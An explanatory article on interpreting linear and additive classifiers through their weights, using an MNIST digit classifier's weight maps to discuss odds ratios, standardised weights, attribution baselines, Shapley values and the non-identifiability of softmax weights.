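# Reading linear and additive models through their weights, with a digit classifier's pixel maps as the example

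## A linear digit classifier and the pictures of its weights

A linear classifier is a statistical model that sorts inputs into classes using a weighted sum. It multiplies each input value by a learned number, called a weight or coefficient, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Logistic regression is the best-known example. Linear classifiers have a reputation for being easy to understand, and some users choose them because of it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which trains credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

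When the inputs are the pixels of an image, anyone can inspect the weights by eye using a weight map, a picture that shows each weight at its pixel's position, coloured by its value. Introductory courses often show such maps for a classifier of handwritten digits. The maps look easy to read, but it is hard to say exactly what they show.

### The digits

The digits usually come from MNIST, a public collection of small images that LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*. They assembled it from two sets of handwritten digits from NIST, the American standards agency. Census Bureau employees wrote one set, and high-school students, whose digits are harder to recognise, wrote the other. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and no writer contributed to both groups.

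They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass at the middle of a 28 by 28 frame. The strokes of different people's 3s therefore fall in roughly the same places, and the outermost pixels are blank in almost every image. Each pixel is stored as a whole number from 0 (background) to 255 (full ink), with greys along the edges of the strokes. Users commonly divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

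### The classifier

The classifier takes the 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values as a list, x₁ to x₇₈₄. *MNIST for ML beginners*, an introductory tutorial for the TensorFlow software library, points out that the order of the list doesn't matter as long as it is the same for every image. The model has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so any shape in a weight map comes from the digits. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, training would produce the same weights, with their positions scrambled to match.

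With two classes, say 0 and 1, the model has one weight per pixel and one further number, the intercept b. It computes

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄.

The score z is the logit. The logistic function turns it into the probability that the image is a 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Solving for z gives z = log(p / (1 − p)), so the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 means even odds, and a logit of 2 means a probability of about 0.88. cdds-uiuc's *Logistic Regression*, an online teaching notebook, fits this model to 10,610 images of 0s and 1s. One test image has a logit of −22.03, which means odds of about 3.7 billion to one that it is a 0.

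With ten digits the model has a separate set of 784 weights and an intercept for each digit, 7,850 numbers in all, and computes ten logits, z₀ to z₉. The softmax formula turns them into ten probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₉)).

Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) work through the arithmetic for a four-pixel image in their Stanford lecture slides, *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*. The pixels have unscaled values of 56, 231, 24 and 2. The class "cat" has weights of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and an intercept of 1.1, so its logit is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. In another example, three classes have logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.13, 0.87 and 0.001.

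Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one image the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct digit. An image of a 9 has a loss of 0.22 if the model gives it a probability of 0.8 of being a 9, and a loss of 3.0 if that probability is only 0.05. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the average loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. *MNIST for ML beginners* starts with every weight at zero and takes 1,000 such steps, each on a fresh batch of 100 training images. The trained model classifies about 92% of the test images correctly.

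Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, report nearly the same accuracy, 92.50%, for a plain linear classifier they used as a baseline for their own loss function. That leaves about 750 errors in 10,000 images, which is poor for this task. LeCun and colleagues list an error rate of 0.95% for a 1998 convolutional network (a layered network designed for images) and 0.23% for a 2012 committee of 35 such networks.

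In the lecture notes *Deep Neural Networks*, Bochman (2017) attributes the weakness to rigidity. Such a classifier is in effect one fixed template per digit and picks the one that overlaps most with the ink, but people write the same digit in too many ways for any single template to fit. An older result in LeCun and colleagues' list is consistent with this account. A linear classifier from 1998 misread 12.0% of the test images, and straightening slanted digits beforehand cut that to 8.4%, although straightening only aligns the strokes and adds no new information about them. The linear model is still used as a teaching example because a person can follow every step from pixel to probability, which is much harder with a committee of 35 networks.

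### From 784 weights to a picture

Cutting the list of 784 weights for one class into 28 rows of 28 turns it into a map. Johnson (2022), in lecture slides from the University of Michigan, does this with the four-pixel example, whose "cat" weights become a two-by-two image with 0.2 and −0.5 on top and 0.1 and 2.0 below. For the digits, the code in *MNIST classification using multinomial logistic + L1*, a worked example from the Python library scikit-learn, draws ten maps side by side. They share one colour scale centred on zero, so a given shade stands for the same weight in every map. Blue cells are positive and red cells are negative.

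The map for 0 is usually the easiest to interpret. It has a patch of strongly negative weights in the middle and an uneven ring of positive ones around it. Most other digits have ink in the centre of the frame and a 0 does not, so ink there lowers the logit for 0. The same negative centre appears in Towards Data Science's *Beautiful visual model interpretation of classification strategies*, which uses digits in Kannada, a script of southern India whose zero is also a closed loop. The map for 1 typically has a positive upright bar with negative flanks.

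The other maps are harder to read. A viewer who knows which digit to look for can often find pieces of it, such as an arc of a 3 or the foot of a 2, among blotches of both signs. A weight map is not a picture of the average digit, and even a part that every example shares can be missing from it. In the 2012 lecture *A simple example of learning*, Geoffrey Hinton showed the weights of a similar classifier and noted that the map for 9 had no positive weights below the halfway line, even though every 9 has a stem there. His explanation was that a 7 has one too, so the lower half does little to separate the two digits, and the model has to rely on whether the top holds a loop or a bar.

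### Three questions about one cell

Someone who asks what a cell in a weight map means may be asking any of three questions, and the answers can differ for the same pixel.

The sensitivity question is how the model's output would change if a given pixel changed. It concerns only the model. For the logit, the answer is the pixel's weight. Adding 0.1 of ink to a pixel with weight w changes the logit by 0.1 × w, regardless of the rest of the image.

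Whether a pixel carries information about the digit is a question about handwriting. One could answer it without training a classifier, by comparing how much ink the pixel has in images of 0s, 1s and so on.

How much a pixel contributes to an image's score depends on the model, the image, and the baseline used for comparison. If the baseline is a blank page, the contribution is the pixel's weight times its value. The notebook from cdds-uiuc draws these contributions in a third panel, beside the weights and the image, and the panel is empty wherever the image has no ink.

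The answers can differ widely for a pixel in the extreme corner. It is blank in every training image, so it carries no information about the digits there and adds nothing to their scores, since any weight times zero is zero. Its weight can still be well away from zero, as many weights near the edge were in the maps that Baek and colleagues drew for their ordinary linear classifier. A stray mark in that corner would then change the logits.

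The centre pixel of a neatly written 0 is highly informative, and its weight in the map for 0 is strongly negative. Measured against a blank page, its contribution to the logit for 0 is zero, because the pixel has no ink. Measured against the average training image, its contribution is positive. If the weight were −2 and the average ink at that spot 0.5, the missing ink would add −2 × (0 − 0.5) = 1 to the logit.

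*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark comparison of interpretable models, describes linear models as ones where the "magnitude and sign directly indicate contribution". This description is loose because it confuses contribution with sensitivity. In the "cat" example, the largest weight, 2.0, contributes only 4.0 to the logit, while the weight of −0.5 contributes −115.5 because it multiplies a much brighter pixel. We can determine sensitivity from the weights alone, but we also need the image to determine contribution and the data to determine information.

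The same questions apply to additive models, which keep the sum but replace each product of weight and input with a learned curve, so that the logit becomes z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₇₈₄(x₇₈₄). A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line whose slope is the weight. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) argues that additive models keep much of the interpretability of linear ones because no input's effect depends on the value of another.

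### The case for such models, and a doubt

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for models that people can read directly. She criticizes the practice of training a black box, a model too complicated or too secret to inspect, and then fitting a second, simpler model to explain it. She argues that the second model cannot match the first everywhere, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

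Rudin's main example concerns the weights of a linear model. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. It approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so ProPublica's model could put weight on race even if COMPAS did not use it.

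This objection does not apply to a weight map of a linear digit classifier, because the ten maps and ten intercepts are the whole classifier rather than an approximation of it. Rudin's other main claim, that interpretable models need not be less accurate, applies less well. She reports that in her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%. But she makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past crimes, and grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Classifying digits from raw pixels falls under that exception. On MNIST, using a linear model means accepting 7.5% error instead of 0.23% in exchange for a map that is faithful to the model.

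A faithful map is not necessarily an understandable one. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) raised this problem early. For a model with few inputs, listing the largest contributions to a prediction gives a fair picture of how the model reached it. But with a million inputs, as in genomics, the evidence may be spread so thinly that no short list conveys it.

Lipton turned this doubt into a general argument by separating several meanings of transparency. One is simulatability, which means that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. The digit classifier fails this test because one prediction takes 7,840 multiplications. Lipton concludes that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that one with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin similarly treats sparsity, the use of only a few inputs, as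 a useful measure of interpretability for structured data, because people can handle only about seven items at once. Drawing the weights as a map partly avoids this limit, since a reader can see all 784 coloured cells together, but a reader who sees a ring with a hole in it still hasn't worked through the calculation.

People may also mean that each part of the model makes sense by itself, which Lipton calls decomposability. Pixels do fairly well as inputs, since "ink at row 14, column 14" is easy to understand, but the meaning of a pixel's weight is less clear. Lipton gives the example of a model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. The people who get vaccinated are often the people most at risk, so without those other inputs the vaccination weight also reflects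 their effects. The same problem arises in a digit classifier, where each pixel is added to 783 others, many of which go dark and light along with it.

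## What the sign and size of one weight state

In the two-class classifier that separates 0s from 1s, suppose one pixel gains one unit of ink and the other 783 stay unchanged. That pixel's term in the logit goes from wx to w(x + 1), which adds the pixel's weight, w, to the logit.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so adding w to it multiplies the odds by e^w:

new odds = e^(z + w) = e^w × e^z = e^w × old odds.

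Statisticians call the factor e^w an odds ratio. A weight of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 2.23, a weight of −0.8 multiplies them by 0.45, and a weight of 0 leaves them unchanged. When several pixels change together, their effects on the logit add, so their effects on the odds multiply. If a short stroke fills ten neighbouring pixels with ink, and each has a weight of 0.2, the logit rises by 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.4.

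The sign of a weight depends on which class the modeller coded as positive. Here the logit is for the digit 1, so a positive weight means that more ink at that pixel raises the odds of a 1. If the modeller had coded the 0s as positive, the classifier would make the same decisions, but every weight and the intercept would have the opposite sign.

### From log-odds to probability

An odds ratio of 2.23 does not multiply the probability by 2.23. To find the new probability, one converts the old one to odds, multiplies, and converts back. For a weight of 0.8 and one more unit of ink:

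| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0225 | 0.022 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.23 | 0.690 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 42.3 | 0.977 |

The same weight raises a probability of 50% by 19 percentage points and a probability of 95% by less than 3. The probability grows by nearly the same factor as the odds only when it is very small, as in the first row.

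Calculus gives the general rule. Differentiating p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) with respect to z gives e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))², which equals p(1 − p). The logit changes by w per unit of ink, so by the chain rule the slope of the probability is

w × p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, so a weight of 0.8 gives a slope of at most 0.2. At p = 0.95 the slope is 0.038. Both slopes are larger than the actual change in probability from a full unit of ink (0.190 and 0.027 in the table), because the curve flattens as the probability rises.

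When the odds are far from even, a change in log-odds barely changes the probability. For the test image from the cdds-uiuc notebook, one more unit of ink at a pixel with weight 0.8 would cut the odds of a 0 from 3.7 billion to one to about 1.7 billion to one, but change the probability by less than a billionth. A weight has the same effect on every image only when the reader measures the effect in log-odds.

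The size of a weight also depends on the unit of its input. If users divide the pixel values by 255, one unit is the whole range from blank to full ink. If they keep the values from 0 to 255, one unit is a barely visible step of grey, and a weight of 0.8 in the same classifier becomes 0.0031. *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations* (Gelman, 2007) gives an example from a survey of men's earnings. The coefficient of height in a regression of log earnings is 0.024 if height is in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles. All three describe the same relationship, although the choice of unit does affect the predictions when training penalises large weights.

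### Comparing one weight with another

All pixels share a unit, so their raw weights can be compared as sensitivities. The pixel with the larger weight moves the logit more for the same added ink. That pixel does not necessarily matter more to the classification of real digits, because some pixels vary a great deal from image to image and others hardly vary.

A pixel near the border might have full ink in one training image out of 1,000 and be blank in the rest. If its weight is 3, full ink there multiplies the odds by about 20, but the weight has no effect on the other 999 images. A pixel near the centre with a weight of only 0.8 affects far more images because it has ink more often.

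The usual remedy is the standardised weight, the raw weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its input. It gives the change in the logit when the input rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount for that input. The border pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.032, so its standardised weight is 3 × 0.032, or roughly 0.1. If the ink at the central pixel has a standard deviation of 0.45, its standardised weight is 0.36. The border pixel's raw weight is nearly four times as large as the central pixel's, but its standardised weight is about a quarter as large. A corner pixel that is blank in every training image has a standard deviation of zero, so its standardised weight is zero however large its raw weight is.

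Standardising is most useful when inputs have different units. Gelman fitted a logistic regression to predict which New York apartments have rodents. The raw coefficient for the number of physical defects was 0.49, almost the same as the 0.51 for an indicator of whether the residents were Hispanic. But the indicator can only be 0 or 1, while the number of defects varies more widely. After Gelman rescaled the count, its coefficient rose to 1.47, while the indicator's stayed at 0.51.

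Gelman divides inputs by two standard deviations instead of one. A yes-or-no input that is evenly split has a standard deviation of 0.5, so two standard deviations equal the full step from no to yes, and the rescaled coefficients of other inputs become comparable with its coefficient. He notes that the scheme fits rare inputs badly, because when only 10% of cases are a yes, two standard deviations come to 0.6, less than the full step. He suggests that this may be reasonable, since comparing the extremes could overstate the importance of a rare condition. The border pixel is an extreme example of a rare input.

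Standardised weights have been criticised for decades, for example in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986). The main objection is that a standardised weight combines how strongly the output depends on an input with how much that input happened to vary in the sample. *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients*, from the University of Virginia Library, shows this with simulations. In one, a unit of x raises the outcome by exactly 2 in both of two populations, but the standard deviation of x is 5 in the first and 9 in the second, so the standardised coefficients are about 10 and 18. In another, the true slopes are 1 and 2 and the standard deviations are 9 and 4, so the standardised coefficients are about 9 and 8, which ranks the weaker relationship first. Larger samples do not help, because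 the problem isn't sampling error.

The University of Virginia Library also describes a real case from a 1991 follow-up paper by Greenland and others. The Pooling Project and the Honolulu Heart Study both used logistic regression to relate cholesterol to coronary heart disease. The Pooling Project analysis covered people aged 40 to 59, while most of the Honolulu subjects were 60 to 75. If cholesterol varies with age, its standard deviation probably differs between the two groups, and standardising would then make the two studies' coefficients harder to compare.

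The same thing can happen with digits if someone keeps the trained classifier but replaces MNIST with images whose digits are badly centred. Ink then reaches the border more often, so the standard deviations there rise, and so do the standardised weights, although no weight in the model has changed. This is a serious objection to reading a standardised weight as a property of the classifier. The objection is much weaker if the question is how much a pixel moves the logit across a particular collection of images, because that answer should change when the collection does. The raw weight is still the right number for working out how a stray mark at the border changes the logit.

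### Explaining the score of one image

Unlike a weight, a pixel's contribution depends on the image and on the baseline. Call the ink of the baseline image r₁ to r₇₈₄. Subtracting its logit from the logit of the image removes the intercept and leaves

z(image) − z(baseline) = w₁(x₁ − r₁) + … + w₇₈₄(x₇₈₄ − r₇₈₄).

Each term is the contribution of one pixel, and together the terms account for the whole difference. The formula holds for any baseline.

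With a blank page as the baseline, a pixel's contribution is wx, which is zero where there is no ink, so missing ink can never count as evidence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this problem using a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were zero, which would be fatal, a baseline of zero would attribute none of the predicted high risk to blood sugar.

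With the average training image as the baseline, a pixel's contribution is w(x − mean), so a pixel without ink still contributes where ink is common. The two baselines can give the same pixel's contribution opposite signs. For example, a model might have only two pixels, one at the centre of the frame and one at the side, and a logit for the digit 1 against the digit 0, with an intercept of −0.4. The image is a faint 0.

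| | Weight | Average ink | Ink in this image | Contribution from a blank page | Contribution from the average image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre pixel | +3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Side pixel | −2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Logit of the baseline | | | | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Logit of the image | | | | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The model gives the image a 0.73 probability of being a 0. Measured from a blank page, all the pixel evidence for a 0 comes from the ink at the side. Measured from the average image, it all comes from the empty centre, and the side pixel counts slightly in favour of a 1 because its ink is fainter than average. Both columns add up correctly, and they differ only because they compare the image with different baselines.

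A third question is why the image is a 0 rather than a 1. The natural baseline is a typical 1, with ink of, say, 0.9 at the centre and 0.1 at the side. The baseline logit is then 2.1. The centre contributes −2.7 and the side −0.4, so both pixels now count towards a 0.

Using the average image as the baseline has two drawbacks. First, the average depends on which images are in the training set. If the training set held more 1s, the average ink at the centre might be 0.7, and the empty centre would contribute −2.1 under the same weights. Second, a pixel that matches the average contributes nothing. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) has an example in which a person's height and weight both equal the average, so neither gets any credit for the prediction.

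Across the training images, the contributions w(x − mean) of one pixel average zero, and their standard deviation is the absolute value of the pixel's standardised weight. This absolute value therefore measures how far the pixel's contribution typically is from zero. For the border pixel, it combines contributions of −0.003 in 999 images with a contribution of almost 3 in the remaining one.

### Why the average baseline gives the Shapley value

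Many users meet the formula w(x − mean) under the name SHAP. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. The players join the game one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the payoff when they join. The rule averages this credit over every possible joining order. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the rule to machine learning. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the model's expected output given only the inputs that have joined so far.

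For a linear model the calculation is short. Assume that the pixels are independent, so that knowing the ink at some pixels gives no information about the others. The best guess for each unknown pixel is then its average. If S is the set of known pixels, the expected logit is

b + (sum of wx over the pixels in S) + (sum of w × mean over the remaining pixels).

Adding pixel i to S replaces the term wᵢ × meanᵢ with wᵢxᵢ, which changes the expected logit by wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ). This change is the same whichever pixels were added earlier, so its average over all orders is also wᵢ(xᵢ − meanᵢ).

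Lundberg and Lee state this result as a corollary, crediting earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, but they mistakenly give the starting value as the intercept b. The starting value has to be the average logit, b plus the sum of w × mean, for the parts to add up to the logit. In the two-pixel example, the average logit is +0.3, while b is −0.4. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves the same formula for linear models with several outputs, so the formula also applies to each of the ten logits in a full digit classifier.

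Neighbouring pixels in handwriting are not independent. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish two ways of filling in the unknown pixels. One draws them independently of the known ones and gives w(x − mean) even when the pixels are correlated. The other uses the correlations and gives different numbers, which are better covered in the discussion of correlated pixels.

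*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) calls the option of ignoring correlations "marginal" and distinguishes it from replacing each unknown input with one fixed value. For a linear model, the two give the same result if the fixed value is the input's average. By the same derivation, an input's contribution in an additive model is the height of its curve at the observed value minus the curve's average height over the training data.

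Chen and colleagues tested w(x − mean) on a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers on a lending site would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by their Shapley values, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another, and recorded how far the log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with w(x − mean) than with the version that uses correlations. This is useful for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but it is weak evidence that one explanation is better in general. Setting an input to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly w(x − mean), so no other ranking could have lowered them further.

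*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this circularity is a general problem. The paper studies the deletion test, a popular way to score explanations of image classifiers. The tester replaces pixels with some filler, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and a good explanation should make the logit drop quickly. The paper proves that, for a linear model, the best ranking depends on the filler. Replacing a pixel with zero lowers the logit by wx, so ranking by wx is best. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the logit shifts by w/2 on average, whatever ink was there, and the best ranking uses the weights alone. A linear model has no hidden workings, so the disagreement between these rankings must come from the choice of filler. The paper reports the same instability in a deep network, a ResNet50, where the order of more than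 15 explanation methods changed with the filler.

Contributions also depend on whether the output is the logit or the probability. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, report that Shapley values for the same logit model can differ in sign and ranking between log-odds, probabilities and final decisions. The sign can change even in a one-pixel model. Suppose the intercept is −4 and the weight is 4, and half the training images have no ink at the pixel (0) while half have full ink (1). An image with ink of 0.6 is slightly above the average of 0.5, so the pixel's contribution to the logit is 4 × 0.1 = +0.4. On the probability scale, the training images have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26, while the new image has a probability of 0.17, so the contribution is −0.09. The sign changes because the curve from logit to probability bends, which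 makes the average probability of the training images different from the probability of an image with average ink.

### Swapping ink and background

MNIST codes ink as high and background as low. A photograph of ink on white paper has the opposite coding, because paper reflects more light than ink. The new value of each pixel is x′ = 1 − x. Substituting x = 1 − x′ into the logit shows what happens to the model:

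z = b + sum of w(1 − x′) = (b + sum of w) + sum of (−w)x′.

Replacing each pixel value x with 1 − x gives an equivalent linear model with weights w′ = −w and intercept b′ = b + sum of w. It gives every image the same logit, and so the same probability, as the original model. But the colours on its weight map are reversed. In scikit-learn's colours, the map for 0 would change from a red centre and blue ring to a blue centre and red ring.

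Both maps are correct. The negative centre in the original coding means that ink there lowers the logit for 0, and the positive centre in the new coding means that bare paper there raises it. A reader who doesn't know the coding can't tell from the colour whether the model favours ink or its absence. The intercept also changes meaning, because it is the logit of an image whose values are all zero, which is a blank page in the original coding and solid ink in the new one.

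In the two-pixel model, the swap changes the contributions but not the logit. The weights become −3 and +2, the intercept becomes 0.6, and the faint 0 now has values of 1 and 0.7. The logit is still 0.6 − 3 + 1.4 = −1.0. Weight times value, however, is now −3 for the centre and +1.4 for the side, where it used to be 0 and −0.6, so the empty centre has become the strongest evidence for a 0. In general, a pixel's contribution after the swap is −w(1 − x) = w(x − 1), so the recoding moves the baseline from a blank page to one full of ink, even though nobody chose to change it.

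Reversing the pixel scale does not change contributions measured from the average image. Each pixel's average ink changes from mean to 1 − mean and its weight from w to −w, so its contribution becomes −w[(1 − x) − (1 − mean)], which equals w(x − mean). The contributions in the example are still −1.5 and +0.2. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives a similar example of a linear model with gender as an input. With a baseline of zero, being male contributes nothing if the modeller codes men as 0, and −10 if the modeller codes them as 1. With the average as the baseline, the coding makes no difference.

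All this assumes that the weights change along with the images. If the original two-pixel model were given the inverted image, the logit would be +1.2, and the model would give the faint 0 a 0.77 probability of being a 1.

### Attribution maps that change when the model does not

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used a similar but simpler recoding to test methods for explaining neural networks. They added a constant m to the inputs and left the weights unchanged. In a linear model, this adds wm to each input's term wx, and subtracting the sum of wm from the intercept cancels the change exactly. In a network with hidden layers, the same correction to the first layer's intercepts cancels it.

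Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on MNIST images with values from 0 to 1. They built a second network for values from −1 to 0 by adjusting the first-layer intercepts. The two networks had the same weights, made the same predictions and classified 98.3% of the images correctly. An explanation of one should also explain the other, a requirement they call input invariance.

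Some methods passed, including the plain gradient, which was the same for both networks. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, and in a linear model it is the weight map. Multiplying the gradient by the input, which in a linear model gives wx, produced different pictures for the two networks.

Integrated gradients multiplies the difference between the image and a baseline by the average slope of the model's output between them. In a linear model that slope is the weight w, so a pixel with value x and baseline value r gets w(x − r). The maps differed between the two codings when the baseline was all zeros, because zero meant blank paper in the first coding and full ink in the second. They stayed the same when every baseline pixel had the lowest value in the data, since that value shifted from 0 to −1 along with the images.

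This baseline also failed when the shift was less uniform. When Kindermans and colleagues added a picture of a checkered box to every image and corrected the intercepts, the box appeared in the integrated-gradients maps whichever baseline they used. They could also make a picture of their choice appear. To get a value s at a pixel, they added m = s/w − x, which makes w(x + m) equal to s. They used a hand-drawn cat as the target and limited the shifts to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The resulting maps showed a visible cat as the explanation for the digit's classification. The maps from one method, PatternAttribution, never changed, because it relies on how each input varies with the output, and adding a constant does not affect that.

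The cat appears only because the baseline was not shifted along with the image. If the analyst adds m to both, then (x + m) − (r + m) = x − r, and the cat disappears. A baseline set to the average image shifts automatically, because the average of the shifted images is the shifted average. Later theoretical work includes this condition among its axioms. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls it affine scale invariance, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates it with temperature. If an engineer converts a model, its input and its baseline from Fahrenheit to Celsius, the attributions should stay the same. On this view, Kindermans and colleagues exposed careless choices of baseline more than a flaw in integrated gradients. Their warning still applies to anyone who accepts a software default of zero without checking what zero means in the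 data.

*Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) examines a method that multiplies its map by the input as a last step. In a synthetic test, a black box that should have stood out vanished entirely from the map, and it reappeared when the multiplication was removed. In another test, rescaling or normalising the pixel values did not remove the bias against dark pixels. The linear case suggests a reason. Subtracting the mean moves the zero point to the average, so pixels with average brightness drop out of the map instead.

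*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tries several alternatives on a network for colour photographs, and each has a drawback. The valid image farthest from the original differs from it at every pixel, but it carries a lot of information about the original and so hardly represents an absence. A blurred copy biases the attributions toward fine detail. A random image can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many baselines reduces that problem, but the user still has to choose which distribution to draw them from. For a linear model, averaging the contributions over all training images as baselines gives w(x − mean) again. In a network with hidden layers, averaging over many baselines can give a different result from using their average image as the only baseline.

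*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the choice of baseline as part of the question. It argues that dependence on the baseline is "the correct behaviour", and a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one baseline's result as the only possible one. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reports, which includes the baseline, the output being explained (such as a logit or a probability) and any changes made to the values before display. The paper also calls a baseline of zero "almost always wrong" for images. That is too strong for MNIST, where zero is a blank page and "what did the ink add?" is a sensible question. But zero is the wrong baseline for explaining how the hole in a 0 helps the classifier recognise it.

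## Ten classes: why one class's map cannot be read alone

In a two-class classifier, ink on a pixel with a positive weight raises the probability of the positive class on every image. But in the full ten-class digit classifier, ink on a blue cell in the map for 3 does not always make a 3 more likely, because softmax turns a logit into a probability by comparing it with the other nine.

### A change to every map and to no prediction

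Take any list of 784 numbers, c₁ to c₇₈₄, and add it to the weights of all ten classes. For a given image, every logit then rises by the same amount, s = c₁x₁ + … + c₇₈₄x₇₈₄, and the probability of class k becomes

e^(z_k + s) / (e^(z₀ + s) + … + e^(z₉ + s)) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₀) + … + e^(z₉)).

The factor e^s cancels, so no probability changes on any image. If the added list were a drawing of a house, the house would appear in all ten maps, but the classifier would behave exactly as before. Even the map for 0, the easiest to read, can be changed this way. If its centre pixel has a weight of −2, adding 3 to that pixel's weight in every map makes it +1, and the red hole of the 0 turns blue.

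The training data can therefore determine only the differences between classes. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that softmax probabilities depend only on the centred weights, which are each class's weights minus the average over the classes for each input. Of the digit classifier's 7,850 numbers, 785 are arbitrary (one shift per pixel and one for the intercepts), which leaves 7,065.

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) removes the ambiguity by setting all the weights of one reference class to zero, so every other class's weights are differences from it. This gives ordinary logistic regression when there are only two classes. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *Softmax regression* point out that the prediction with two classes depends only on one weight vector minus the other.

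Contributions have the same problem. The shift adds c(x − mean) to a pixel's contribution to each of the ten logits, so the pixel's Shapley value for the logit of 3 alone is as arbitrary as the weight it is computed from.

### Which version training produces

Suppose a classifier has only three classes, the digits 3, 5 and 8, and one pixel on the upper left has weights of 0.5 for a 3, 1.5 for a 5 and 3.0 for an 8. Subtracting their average, 1.67, from each gives centred weights of −1.17, −0.17 and 1.33. Centring changes the weight for 5 from positive to negative, but the classifier's predictions stay identical.

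An L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights to the loss, selects the centred version. A common shift doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, so the penalized loss is lowest when the squares are smallest, which happens when the mean is subtracted. Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Classification of gene microarrays by penalized logistic regression*, use such a penalty to classify cancers from gene activity, and note that the class weights then sum to zero automatically.

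An L1 penalty, which sums the weights' absolute values, selects a different version of the weights. *Regularization Paths for GLMs via Coordinate Descent* proves that the best shift under L1 subtracts the median. For the example pixel this gives −1.0, 0 and 1.5, so the weight for 5 becomes zero. The maps in scikit-learn's worked example come from an L1 penalty, so a blank cell at a pixel like this one would mean that the class's weight is in the middle of the range, and ink there could still affect the class's probability.

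Without any penalty, the result depends on where training starts. For one training image, gradient descent changes class k's weight at a pixel in proportion to (y_k − p_k)x, where y_k is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. Both the y's and the p's sum to one over the ten classes, so the ten changes sum to zero. If all weights start at zero, as in *MNIST for ML beginners*, each pixel's ten weights sum to zero after every step, so the maps are centred.

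If the weights start at random values, their sum at each pixel stays at its starting value, and all ten maps share the same faint noise. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, treat this as a conservation law like those in physics. They show that weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, makes the sum fall exponentially towards zero at a rate independent of the data. In their experiments with VGG-16, an image network, the sums in the final layer followed the predicted curves almost exactly.

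The conservation law fails for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that gives each weight its own step size. Suppose the classifier gives an image of a 3 probabilities of 0.4 for a 3, 0.4 for a 5 and 0.2 for an 8. At a pixel with full ink, plain gradient descent changes the three weights in proportion to +0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, which sum to zero. Adam's first step changes all three by the same amount, up for the 3 and down for the other two, so their sum falls. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes a drift in the output weights of language models to this effect.

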